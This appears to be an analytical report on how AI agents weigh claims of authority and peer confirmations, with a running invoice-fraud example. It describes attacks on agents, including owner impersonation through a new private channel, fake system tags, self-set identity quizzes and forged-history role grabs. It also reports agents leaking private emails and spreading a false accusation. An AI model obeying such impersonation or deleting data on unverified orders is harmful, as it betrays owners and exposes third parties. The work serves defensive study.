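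In the formula, the director's and the colleague's messages raise the agent's estimate of *p*, and the employee's message raises its estimate of *B*, because late wages make speed more valuable. With one sentence, the fraudster can convince the agent that paying today is worth ten times as much, which would lower the threshold from 0.98 to 0.83 and make a *p* of 0.95 enough. An agent shouldn't trust the people whose request it is meant to doubt for its estimate of *B*.

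Estimating *p* against an opponent is difficult too. Fraudsters learn which messages an agent finds convincing and send more of them, so a convincing message is less likely to be honest than past experience suggests. When the possible loss is large, a fixed rule about who may approve what, and how they must prove their identity, is safer than estimating *p* for each message. The threshold suits the many small requests for which nobody has written a rule. It can't replace premise 1 either, because the chief executive can't approve the change even if the agent is 99 per cent sure who sent the message.

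Checking with users causes delay, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking them to confirm trivial steps could also teach them to approve everything automatically. An agent is more likely to get a considered answer if it asks rarely and only when the stakes justify it.

### Requests for more caution

Suppose someone in the post room writes that the new account looks like a scam and asks the agent to hold the payment. If the warning is wrong, the firm loses £400 from a day's delay. If it is right, the firm keeps £20,000. Holding the payment is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is right exceeds 400/20,400, or about 0.02, so the agent can do so on almost anyone's word. The director can also lift the hold in a minute, whereas the firm may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

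In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be careful. Anthropic also says there that pausing or stopping is rarely harmful.

A false "stop" can occasionally leave a crew unpaid, make a firm miss a tender deadline or interrupt a patient's medication, and then *L* is large again. Small delays also add up, since anyone able to trigger a one-day hold could trigger fifty and shut down the accounts department. Some requests only sound cautious. For example, asking the agent to stop emailing the director about record changes because the emails might expose private data would cut out the one person likely to notice the fraud.

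Even a cautious request can begin a role handoff. If the first speaker warns that the supplier's old account is unsafe, a hold on payments to it seems sensible. But the hold also makes the new account look like the only way to get the crew its wages, and the next speaker can then ask for payment to that account. The agent should treat the warning as grounds for a short hold and tell the director, but should not treat it as support for any other change.

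In *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a participant can cause work to pause without having the right to settle the conflict behind the pause. MPAC is a protocol, or set of message rules, for agents that work for different people on shared material, such as two engineers' agents editing the same program. When the agents' plans overlap and nobody resolves the conflict in time, the protocol freezes the disputed part. Only an owner or a designated arbiter may resolve the conflict. Once someone has escalated it, only an arbiter or the party it was escalated to may do so. A participant who kept announcing overlapping plans might still hold up the work for as long as the arbiter was slow to respond.

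### What the two companies' rules say

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America reports that under the new edition, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

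Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it, so a user who claims to be the developer still has only a user's authority. Quoted text, tool results and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless an instruction that has authority gives it to them. The model then discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, has been replaced by a later one at the same level, or looks like a mistake. OpenAI adds that arguments in messages with less authority, including moral arguments that people will die, must not change how the model interprets the higher rules.

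The procedure offers only partial protection against the accounts fraud. If the developer's message reserves approval for the finance director, the colleague can't approve the change. But the fake director's message arrives under the user tag, as the real director's would, so the procedure can't distinguish them. Under the 2025 edition, the model should ask the user before doing anything costly when the origin of an instruction is unclear. The German technology site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a closely related example in the new edition, where an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. The accounts agent also asked, but the fraudster answered. Where several people share the user role, "ask the user" doesn't specify which of them to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious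 answers and teach little about difficult cases, and the invoice example has that weakness.

OpenAI's 2025 rules require the assistant and the user to agree on a scope for delegated work, covering matters such as spending, permitted side effects and when to pause. Only the original user or developer may widen it. Any sub-agent or outside party that takes on part of the job must keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including a request to stop. The October edition adds that the model shouldn't use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction, according to Mowshowitz, and it lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. It also lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could do before. This makes it more important to know who counts as the user in a shared channel.

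Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, starts from a similar ranking of Claude's principals, who are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic and should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company. An operator can tell Claude to trust a user as much as it trusts the operator, but no more. The operator can also divide authority among users, so that one person directs a project's design and another directs its resources. This comes closer than OpenAI's levels to treating standing as a relation between a party, an action and a resource, although Claude depends on the operator to explain the division.

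The constitution also says that if an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. Instructions in documents, search results and sub-agents' outputs likewise count as information rather than orders. Whether a person can instruct Claude is a separate question from what they are owed if they are harmed.

Both companies therefore give a message's place in the conversation more weight than its author's claims about who they are, and neither lets outsiders' instructions bind the model. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character. In March 2026, OpenAI defended having models follow a chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. It argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey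 based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality very broadly. Its October announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, nevertheless asks for more judgment in situations that instructions don't address.

OpenAI's procedure leaves the model to decide whether a passage is a quotation, whether an instruction is a mistake, and which consequences justify asking a question. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment, including how plausible a claimed role is and how much the context supports it. A model can't learn from either document whether the account called "finance director" belongs to the finance director. Unless the developer or operator supplies that fact, a model could follow either set of rules carefully and still pay a fraudster. Models also fall short of the rules in practice, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges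 this about its own deployed models.

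## Claims of authority and how models judge them

When nothing outside a conversation confirms who is writing, a model can judge a claim of authority only by what the messages contain and where they appear. Shapira and colleagues recorded several such judgments in *Agents of Chaos*, their two-week trial of AI agents in February 2026, and some of the judgments were sound.

### The agents and their owners

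The trial used six agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the researchers' real ones. The harness was OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to chat channels, stored memory and tools. The agents used email, ran commands and talked on Discord, a group-chat service. Their memories and operating instructions were ordinary text files, which OpenClaw added to the model's input on every turn. The agents could edit these files, so anyone who persuaded an agent to edit them could change its instructions.

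Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up, controlled its machine and could change its permissions. Chris owned Ash, and Andy owned Doug and Mira. Everyone else was a non-owner. OpenClaw's instructions identified the model's owner but gave the model no way to check whether a given message came from that person.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that serious failures exist, not to measure how often they happen, and they didn't document every failed attempt. In a later online edition, they add that their setup departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which the agents are not meant for several users and untrusted people should not have direct access to a channel such as Discord. The cases therefore show what can happen when someone puts a personal assistant into a group, but they are weaker evidence about OpenClaw used as its makers advise.

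### Strangers who needed no false name

Non-owners often didn't need to impersonate anyone to get agents to comply. One researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to run commands, create and transfer files, and disclose emails that might be private. The agents did most of this without involving their owner, Andy, even when a task had no clear purpose and didn't benefit him. They refused only openly suspicious requests, such as one to hand over their configuration files. Doug showed some loyalty when another researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with Andy. It became suspicious and refused, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

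The largest disclosure in these tests began when a technical fault caused a researcher's email to Ash to go missing, and he complained on Discord. He turned down each remedy Ash offered, then accused Ash of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. Next he told Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash sent him nine emails that were also unrelated to him. Shapira and colleagues describe him as relying on a grievance, a deadline and a precisely specified format, without posing as Ash's owner.

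The same researcher came closer to claiming authority when he wrote to Jarvis. He introduced himself, mentioned the owner by name and said that his whole team would be emailing Jarvis about a project with a deadline. Jarvis listed the owner's recent emails and then supplied their contents, including a social security number and a bank account number, both invented for the test. Jarvis had refused a direct request for the social security number, but it didn't remove the number from the email that contained it. The introduction didn't establish that the researcher had the owner's permission, since someone can know the owner's name and work on a project without having any right to read the owner's mail.

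These results make impersonation harder to study. If an agent gives a file to anyone who asks, giving it to someone posing as its owner doesn't prove that the false name had any effect. A more informative test starts with a person the agent has already refused.

### The same false name in two channels

A non-owner kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash became suspicious, turned them away and said such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord users can change their display names, but each account also has a permanent user ID number. Ash noticed that the ID didn't match and refused.

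The impostor then opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, and made no further check. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files containing its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people, and accepted an order to shut down the system. The impostor also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

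The agent, the impostor and the false name were the same both times, so a difference between models can't explain the result. In the first channel, Ash could compare the ID beside the new name with the one it had already seen, but in the second it had no earlier messages to compare. The accounts agent would be doing the same if it exposed a false finance director in the staff channel and then obeyed the same person in a direct message.

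Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions alongside the display name, so that the agent can compare the two in any channel. They call this a partial remedy because it works only on Discord, and an agent that also reads email needs another way to recognise its owner there. The agent also cannot use the ID to settle a claim that someone has stolen the owner's account.

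Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them found this weakness. Their failures are only mildly reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 64 per cent. Real attackers may do better because they learn from each refusal, as the person who moved to a private channel may have done.

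### An emergency in the owner's name

After the two weeks, a researcher used the same method to pose as Chris again. She falsely told Ash that a named person was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She instructed it to warn everyone in its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the matter on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash sent the email, and within minutes several participants were asking the researcher about it. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

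In this case, one speaker supplied both the permission and the urgency, which a role handoff might divide between two speakers. The researchers didn't test Chris's name and the emergency separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

A reliable identity check would have stopped this impostor, but it would not have corrected Ash's second mistake, which was taking too little care with the accusation itself. Owning an agent gives Chris authority over what it does with its email account, but it doesn't make his accusations true. Ash had reason to be careful with a serious charge against a named person even if the real Chris had made it.

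### Invented system tags

Another researcher tried to pass messages off as coming from the system itself. The first was a fake system announcement containing encoded instructions. The researcher wanted an agent to publish it so that other agents would send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning that data was about to be erased. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to extract data and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

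The researcher then typed what looked like configuration commands, claimed that the safety filters were now off, and asked how to start modern cars without a key. Other messages combined fake administrator tags with a request to play cartoon characters while giving restricted technical information. The agent refused in more than 14 variations, pointing out that fake tags don't confer authority.

That answer is technically correct, since a user who types something that looks like a role tag produces only ordinary text. But a model could have refused these requests without understanding this, because they were harmful no matter who sent them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agent responded to the content of the requests rather than their format or claimed authority.

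This explanation doesn't fit Ash's behaviour in the private channel, where a claimed identity seems to have mattered a great deal. The real Chris could properly have made the impostor's requests, since an owner may well want to erase an agent's memory or shut it down. Ash obeyed in the private channel, where no visible evidence contradicted the name, but refused in the shared channel, where the user ID did. The agent that rejected the invented tags had a different reason to refuse, since the requests were objectionable.

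This explanation fits the false accusation less well, because spreading it was also harmful. Ash may have given the owner's name more weight than the harm, or it may have mistaken the message for a warning that would protect people. Researchers could test this by attaching an invented administrator tag to a routine request that only an owner may make, and by sending the car request under a false owner's name. Without those tests, the 14 refusals are little evidence that Ash would refuse a harmless-looking request, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

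Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a clear representation of whom the agent serves, who else is affected and what it owes each of them. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. The 124 email records fit this description well, as does a separate case in which a researcher used a real breach of privacy to make Ash feel, or at least act, guilty. But Ash distinguished a non-owner from its owner when it had a reliable identifier and something to compare it with, so supplying that information in every channel is at least part of the remedy.

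### Tests that a model sets and grades itself

A model that rightly rejects a claim of authority can still accept it when the speaker offers to prove it. Abbas and Xu (2026) studied one way this happens in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*. They told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 that the user was one of the model's developers, but offered no evidence. All five models rejected the claim.

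Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. They prepared the answers elsewhere, combining public documentation with detailed engineering explanations, and asked the models for one of three verdicts: verified, not verified or cannot verify. They never supplied an employee record, company login or digital signature. Their conversation with Llama was longer and also included questions about its internal workings.

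Claude refused to set the test, explaining that it had no authoritative information to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but treated them as a test of knowledge, and concluded that it could not verify the user's identity. Qwen asked about topics such as training methods, code settings and team organisation. It judged the answers too specific to come from public knowledge, returned "verified", welcomed the user back and offered help with the codebase. Mistral also returned "verified". Llama gave no formal verdict, but it accepted the user as its original developer and proposed that they work together to protect its future.

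Abbas and Xu call such a test a "model-issued pseudo-credential". With *M* for the model, *U* for the user and *R* for the claimed role, they describe it in three steps:

*M*(*R*) → *Q*: the model writes questions *Q* for someone in that role.

*U*(*Q*) → *A*: the user supplies answers *A*.

*M*(*Q*, *A*) → verdict: the model judges the answers to its own questions.

The procedure is circular because the model decides both what a developer ought to know and whether the user knows it, without any independent evidence. An outsider can look up public answers or ask another model for them. If the answers are secret, the model generally has no record to check them against, so a confident invention may look as good as the truth. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and proprietary performance measures, which made its test sound more demanding but gave it no better way to grade the replies.

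Probability shows how little a pass is worth. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(pass | developer) / P(pass | outsider).

Suppose one in 1,000 people who claim to be developers really is one. Suppose also that developers pass a test of that claim 95 per cent of the time, and well-prepared outsiders pass it 80 per cent of the time. Passing then raises the probability that the user is a developer from 0.10 per cent to only 0.12 per cent. Even if just one outsider in ten passed, the probability would remain below 1 per cent.

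A bank's security question differs because the bank can check the reply against an answer it stored before the customer called. The accounts agent could likewise ask for the amount of the last payment to a supplier and compare the reply with its records, although a correct reply would show only that the speaker knew the amount, which many people in the firm might know.

### Accepted identity and actual access

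Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the "verified" status of a false identity changed what the models would disclose, which safety rules applied or which tools the user could use. Both replied that it changed none of these. But a model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong, so attempting a restricted action before and after the "verified" verdict would have been a stronger test.

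After accepting the user as its developer, Llama still refused requests for server names, internal network addresses, passwords for other services and similar secrets. But it began claiming to see details of its own settings and the machines it ran on, and it described cloud servers when it was running on a Windows computer. Abbas and Xu treat these claims as inventions, not leaked secrets.

A mistaken verdict becomes more dangerous if the harness saves it. A summary of the conversation might record the user as a verified developer, and the model could read this as fact in the next session. The impostor could then cite the summary as if it were a second source, although it only repeats the model's earlier mistake. OpenAI's 2025 rules would give the summary no authority by default. Abbas and Xu didn't observe this sequence. They recommend that models decline to set identity quizzes, or explain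 that the answers can show only knowledge, and that no text written by the model be able to change a user's recorded identity.

Abbas and Xu's study is small, with one reported outcome for each model and no version numbers for ChatGPT or Claude. If each outcome comes from a single run, an acceptance is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 2.5 to 100 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The questions and answers also differed from model to model. Abbas and Xu report no run with weak or wrong answers, so it is unclear whether Qwen and Mistral were grading the content at all. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. The study shows that a model can reject a claim and then persuade itself to accept it, but the result of three out of five is not an estimate of how often models do so.

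### What Meta said about its support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner. The assistant helped people who were locked out of their accounts and could email password reset links. Attackers asked it to send the links to their own email addresses.

Many accounts of the incident say the chatbot was deceived. Reuters, in the Miami Herald's *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, reported that attackers talked the assistant into giving them access to high-profile accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*, also wrote that hackers tricked it, though he said they did so simply by asking. The Swiss university EPFL went further in *How attackers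 persuade AI agents to break the rules*, writing that Meta had admitted that attackers tricked the assistant with social engineering, which means manipulating a target through conversation.

Meta's own letters contain no such admission. Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check whether the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent the link to an unfamiliar address it should have rejected. A week later, Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that "a bug in our account recovery system" might have let someone into their accounts between 17 April and 31 May.

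In both versions, an attacker asked for a link, the assistant complied, and no software stopped it. The versions differ over which part failed. If Meta designed the assistant to pass on requests and left the checking to other code, the model may never have judged whether the speaker owned the account, in which case the attackers didn't need to be convincing. Meta has an interest in describing the failure as an ordinary bug, but its explanation is specific, and the press reports don't contradict it.

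One person's request was enough, so the incident was not a multi-party role handoff. Whittaker reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were affected. The true number may be lower, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, because the count may include owners recovering their own accounts.

Meta turned off the assistant, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back. Software can compare the address in a request with the one on file, so the fix doesn't require a model that is better at spotting liars. The attackers failed to get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone, regardless of what anyone has told the assistant.

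## Colleagues who confirm the claim

In the accounts fraud, the purchasing colleague vouched for the new account number but gave no order. The more likely the agent would be to receive the same confirmation for a false request, the less that confirmation should reassure it.

### What three confirmations are worth

Suppose the agent thinks an unexpected request to change bank details has a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. Every colleague the agent asks will confirm a genuine request, but each also has a 20 per cent chance of confirming a false one, perhaps through carelessness or a wish to be helpful. Three colleagues confirm this request.

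Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest in odds. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the request is genuine. A colleague is five times as likely to confirm a genuine request as a false one (a probability of 1 versus 0.2), so each confirmation multiplies the odds by five. If the three colleagues decide independently, their confirmations multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, to 125 to 99, a probability of about 56 per cent.

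Now suppose that if the request is false, a single controller sends all three messages with probability 0.2 and otherwise sends none. The second and third messages then add no evidence to the first, so the odds rise only to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 per cent.

Usually the agent can't tell which situation it is in. Let *c* be the chance that a false request has a single controller behind all its confirmations, *q* the chance that one source confirms a false request, and *n* the number of confirmations. Then

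new odds = old odds × 1 / [*cq* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ].

If *c* is 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104. The odds grow by a factor of 9.6, and the probability reaches about 9 per cent.

| Confirmations | All independent | Even chance of a single controller | Certainly a single controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 56% | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 9% | 5% |

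With an even chance of a single controller, the probability levels off because *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero while *cq* stays constant. The odds can grow by a factor of at most 1/(*cq*) = 10, so even a thousand confirmations would raise the probability only to about 9 per cent. It could reach 50 per cent only if *c* were below about 5 per cent. Confirmations from three colleagues known to be independent would raise the probability far more than confirmations from hundreds who may not be. Given the stakes, the agent needed a probability of roughly 98 per cent before paying at once. Six independent confirmations would be enough to reach that level, but it would stay out of reach however many possibly linked colleagues confirmed the claim.

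The example favours the agent by assuming that a fraudster has the confirmations ready only one time in five. A fraudster who knows that the agent asks around will have them ready every time. In that case, three confirmations raise the probability that the claim is true from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent when *c* is 0.5, and leave it at 1 per cent when it is certain that there is a single controller.

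*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that multiplying agents' odds, or equivalently adding their logarithms, requires the agents' judgments to be independent given the truth. Communication between agents generally destroys that independence, so one confident mistake early in a discussion can produce many matching votes.

### Identical messages, different evidence

Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that an agent can't, in general, work out from the messages alone whether they are independent. Suppose two reports both answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and each report has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is 70 per cent. If the reports are independent, it is about 84.5 per cent. The text is the same in both cases, so any rule based only on the text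 must give the same probability for both, and it will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in at least one of them. This is true even if the agent knows exactly how reliable each reporter is.

The title refers to the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network creates many identities. Bara's version concerns information. A report *Z* is an epistemic Sybil if, given the reports *R* already received, it tells the reader nothing more about the truth Θ, or in the notation of information theory

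*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

Colleagues can honestly confirm a false claim. If three purchasing officers all read the new account number in the same forged email, their confirmations add no evidence beyond the email itself.

Most real cases fall somewhere between a copy and a fresh observation. Several people who read one document may correct each other's misreadings, but they can't correct an error in the document. In a simple statistical model with normally distributed errors, Bara shows that *m* reports carry the weight of

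*m*ₑ = *m* / [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)]

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At *ρ* = 0 every report counts in full. At *ρ* = 1 they count as one between them, and for anything in between the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read invented memos and estimated a fictional company's revenue. Software then combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. When the software treated the reports as independent, the range contained the true figure in 94 per cent of cases with one report, but in only 26 per cent with 32 reports on the same memo. When the software accounted for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85 and 94 per cent. The two methods did equally well with 16 reports from 16 different memos, so the shared source caused the drop,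 not the number of reports.

The readings also shared mistakes because one model had made them all, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.72. Allowing for both the memo and the model, *ρ* is about 0.81, and 32 reports are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. An office that asks three copies of the same model to check a bank detail has roughly the same problem, even if each copy has a different name and job title.

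In Bara's test, similar wording was a poor guide to whether reports shared a source. A program grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were. Its average number of groups changed by 1.43 when Bara altered how the reports looked, but by only 0.04 when the number of real sources changed fourfold. Such a program would probably count a fraudster who gives each persona a different style as several witnesses.

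A reviewer with access to the original evidence may not correct a false claim either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* describes agents that read one shared feed and drew a false connection between the items in it. In this 2026 study, the agents' acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50 per cent both under majority voting and when a judge that could see the original material reviewed it. The agents could offer different explanations that all depended on the same unverified link.

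One person can also easily supply many voices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or one person for every 90 or so agents. Owning many agents isn't fraud, but a system that treated each Moltbook account as a separate opinion could overcount the opinions by a factor of about 90.

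### Telling a model to count each source once

An obvious instruction is to count each source once, however many messages it produces. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how this instruction affects recent models. Each problem had a hidden answer, 0 or 1, and two sources that produced three reports each. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers varied how far reports from the same source shared their errors, and the prompt gave the exact figures, so every problem had a correct probability.

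Three agreeing reports from one source were equivalent to three separate reports when their errors were independent. As the errors became more dependent, the three reports were equivalent to 1.70 separate reports, then 1.27, and finally one when they were bound to agree. The rule "count once" is therefore exactly right only in that last case.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems with independent errors, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error built into the rule, so their answers without the instruction must have been close to perfect. The instruction increased Claude Haiku 5.5's error when the reports' errors were independent and reduced it by a similar amount when the reports were bound to agree. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule's output in only 165 of the 744 problems, but its answers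 still improved slightly.

So the stronger models could weigh reports correctly when somebody told them how the reports were related. In a role handoff, either nobody tells the agent this or the controller lies about it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a claimed source changes the weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the transcript authenticates the claim. A purchasing colleague who mentions a telephone call to the supplier is making such a claim. The agent should ask how the colleague reached the supplier, but it can trust the answer only as far as it trusts the colleague.

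### Following a majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the actors on some trials. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models as the subjects and other agents, or text attributed to other agents, as the actors.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered last, after six other agents. When all six gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o went wrong on 24 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly alone, Llama 3.1 405B on 10 per cent, and the small Qwen2-7B on 95 per cent.

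The group's record also mattered. For the largest model in each of five families, the average rate was 23.5 per cent when the group gave a wrong answer with no history, and 31.3 per cent when the group had answered earlier questions correctly. An attacker could exploit this by having a false colleague be right about small things first. The models did even worse when the group had been wrong before and was now right. They went wrong on 47 per cent of the questions they could answer alone, apparently because they had learned to distrust the group. An attacker could in principle make an agent reject the truth by having a discredited persona state it.

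Those models are now old, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word. They first asked each model to fill each blank 100 times, to learn which words it chose most often. Then they offered the model pairs of words, along with two fillers, and told it that some number of other participants had all chosen the word it had chosen less often.

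When both words were among the model's favourites, one other participant made it choose the less favoured word 22 percentage points more often on average, and ten participants made it do so 49 points more often. Most of the growth came by the fifth participant. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The effect depended heavily on how plausible the word was. Ten participants moved the models 30 points towards a word close in meaning that the models had never offered themselves, but did not move them towards a word with a quite different meaning.

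Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Several words can fit a blank, and other people's choices are decent evidence about which fits best. The models' refusal to follow the group to an absurd answer is also encouraging, but it would do little to protect the accounts agent. A false account number doesn't look absurd, and the model has no independent reason to think a different one belongs to the scaffolder. The experiment didn't test bank details, but if the pattern carries over to them, a false number is the sort of answer on which a model would follow its colleagues.

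Whether a model accepts a claim also depends on who the colleagues appear to be. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed them seven peers who agreed on a wrong one. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of trials when nobody had a group label, in 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and in 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Even meaningless groups had an effect, and a model assigned to a "blue" group followed a "green" majority only 4.2 per cent of the time. However, the models hardly discounted human majorities.

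In Asch's work, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. An ally helped the models in the study by Soffer and colleagues much less. An ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no clear difference. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. An honest objection from outside the department could therefore make the accounts agent more likely to believe its apparent teammates. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic conformity rate, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the group effects.

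Speakers may matter less than these designs suggest. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open models, all small by current standards, by showing them six lines asserting a wrong answer. When the lines had no named speaker, the models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers. Labelling each line with a numbered person lowered the rate to 57.4 per cent, and presenting the lines as the views of an expert panel raised it to 79.4 per cent. Only asking the models to check their answers again changed 10.3 per cent.

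Hu and Qu also used two of the models to compare one line repeated several times with the same number of separately named speakers. The repeated line had a stronger effect at every length they report, with 91.6 per cent against 51.3 for a single line and 74.7 against 62.7 for six. Part of what looks like deference to colleagues may simply be a response to text in the prompt. The models assigned their new wrong answers an average probability of 92 per cent, so a harness that asked for human help only when a model was unsure would have missed most of these errors. It is unknown whether the same holds for the largest current models.

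The rates differ between experiments (13 per cent in one, 66 in another) because the models, questions and prompts differ, so only comparisons within an experiment are very informative. Zero would not be the right target, because an agent that ignored all its colleagues would lose their correct confirmations along with the false ones. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) found that models struggled both to resist misinformation from their peers and to use good information from them to correct mistakes.

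Adding honest colleagues doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one persuasive dishonest agent among models debating a question. The dishonest agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. Adding more agents or more rounds of debate did not reliably help.

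All of these experiments concern questions of fact. The peers claimed no authority and the model had nothing to authorise, so the results measure how much weight a model gives to people who vouch for an answer, not whether it would mistake their support for permission. A model that accepts a wrong answer under pressure might still refuse to change a bank record without the director's approval, while one that gets every fact right might treat three colleagues' agreement as enough.

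Researchers could separate the two by giving an agent a written rule that only the director may approve a change, and then having one, three or ten colleagues vouch for a change that the director hasn't approved. The number of colleagues should make no difference. If the agent complied more often when more colleagues vouched, it would be treating agreement as a substitute for authority.

### A subagent that wants more of the work

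*The Show-Up Attack*, published in October 2026, comes closer to that question, because the attacker wants a role it has no right to. Zhang and colleagues built a simulated team of a supervisor and nine subagents. The harness gave each subagent only its own tools and let no agent change anyone's permissions, but it left the supervisor free to choose whom to consult. Every successful attack therefore came from a decision by the supervisor or an honest subagent, not from a failure of the access controls.

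Each session in the main experiment began with a task that belonged to the attacker, which used it to make its case. Two to four ordinary tasks followed. The attack succeeded on a later task outside the attacker's responsibilities if the attacker influenced how the supervisor assigned that task or took over assigning it. Without an attack, the would-be attackers became involved in such tasks only 0.3 to 1.6 per cent of the time.

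Besides the bare claim of a wider role and the forged history, Zhang and colleagues tried four other strategies. The attacker can pretend that an earlier job is still running and that new requests are part of it. It can persuade honest subagents to recommend it, or work with accomplices that refuse any task unless it comes through the attacker. Lastly, it can ask the supervisor to check a web page that the attacker wrote. These are the success rates when one model played every agent:

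| Model | Bare claim | Forged history | Forged ongoing task | Misled peers | Colluding peers | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 64% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 99% | 96% | 97% | 19% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 69% | 68% | 70% | 9% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 68% | 68% | 74% | 39% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16% | 63% | 32% | 43% | 4% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 53% | 26% | 35% | 1% | 35% |

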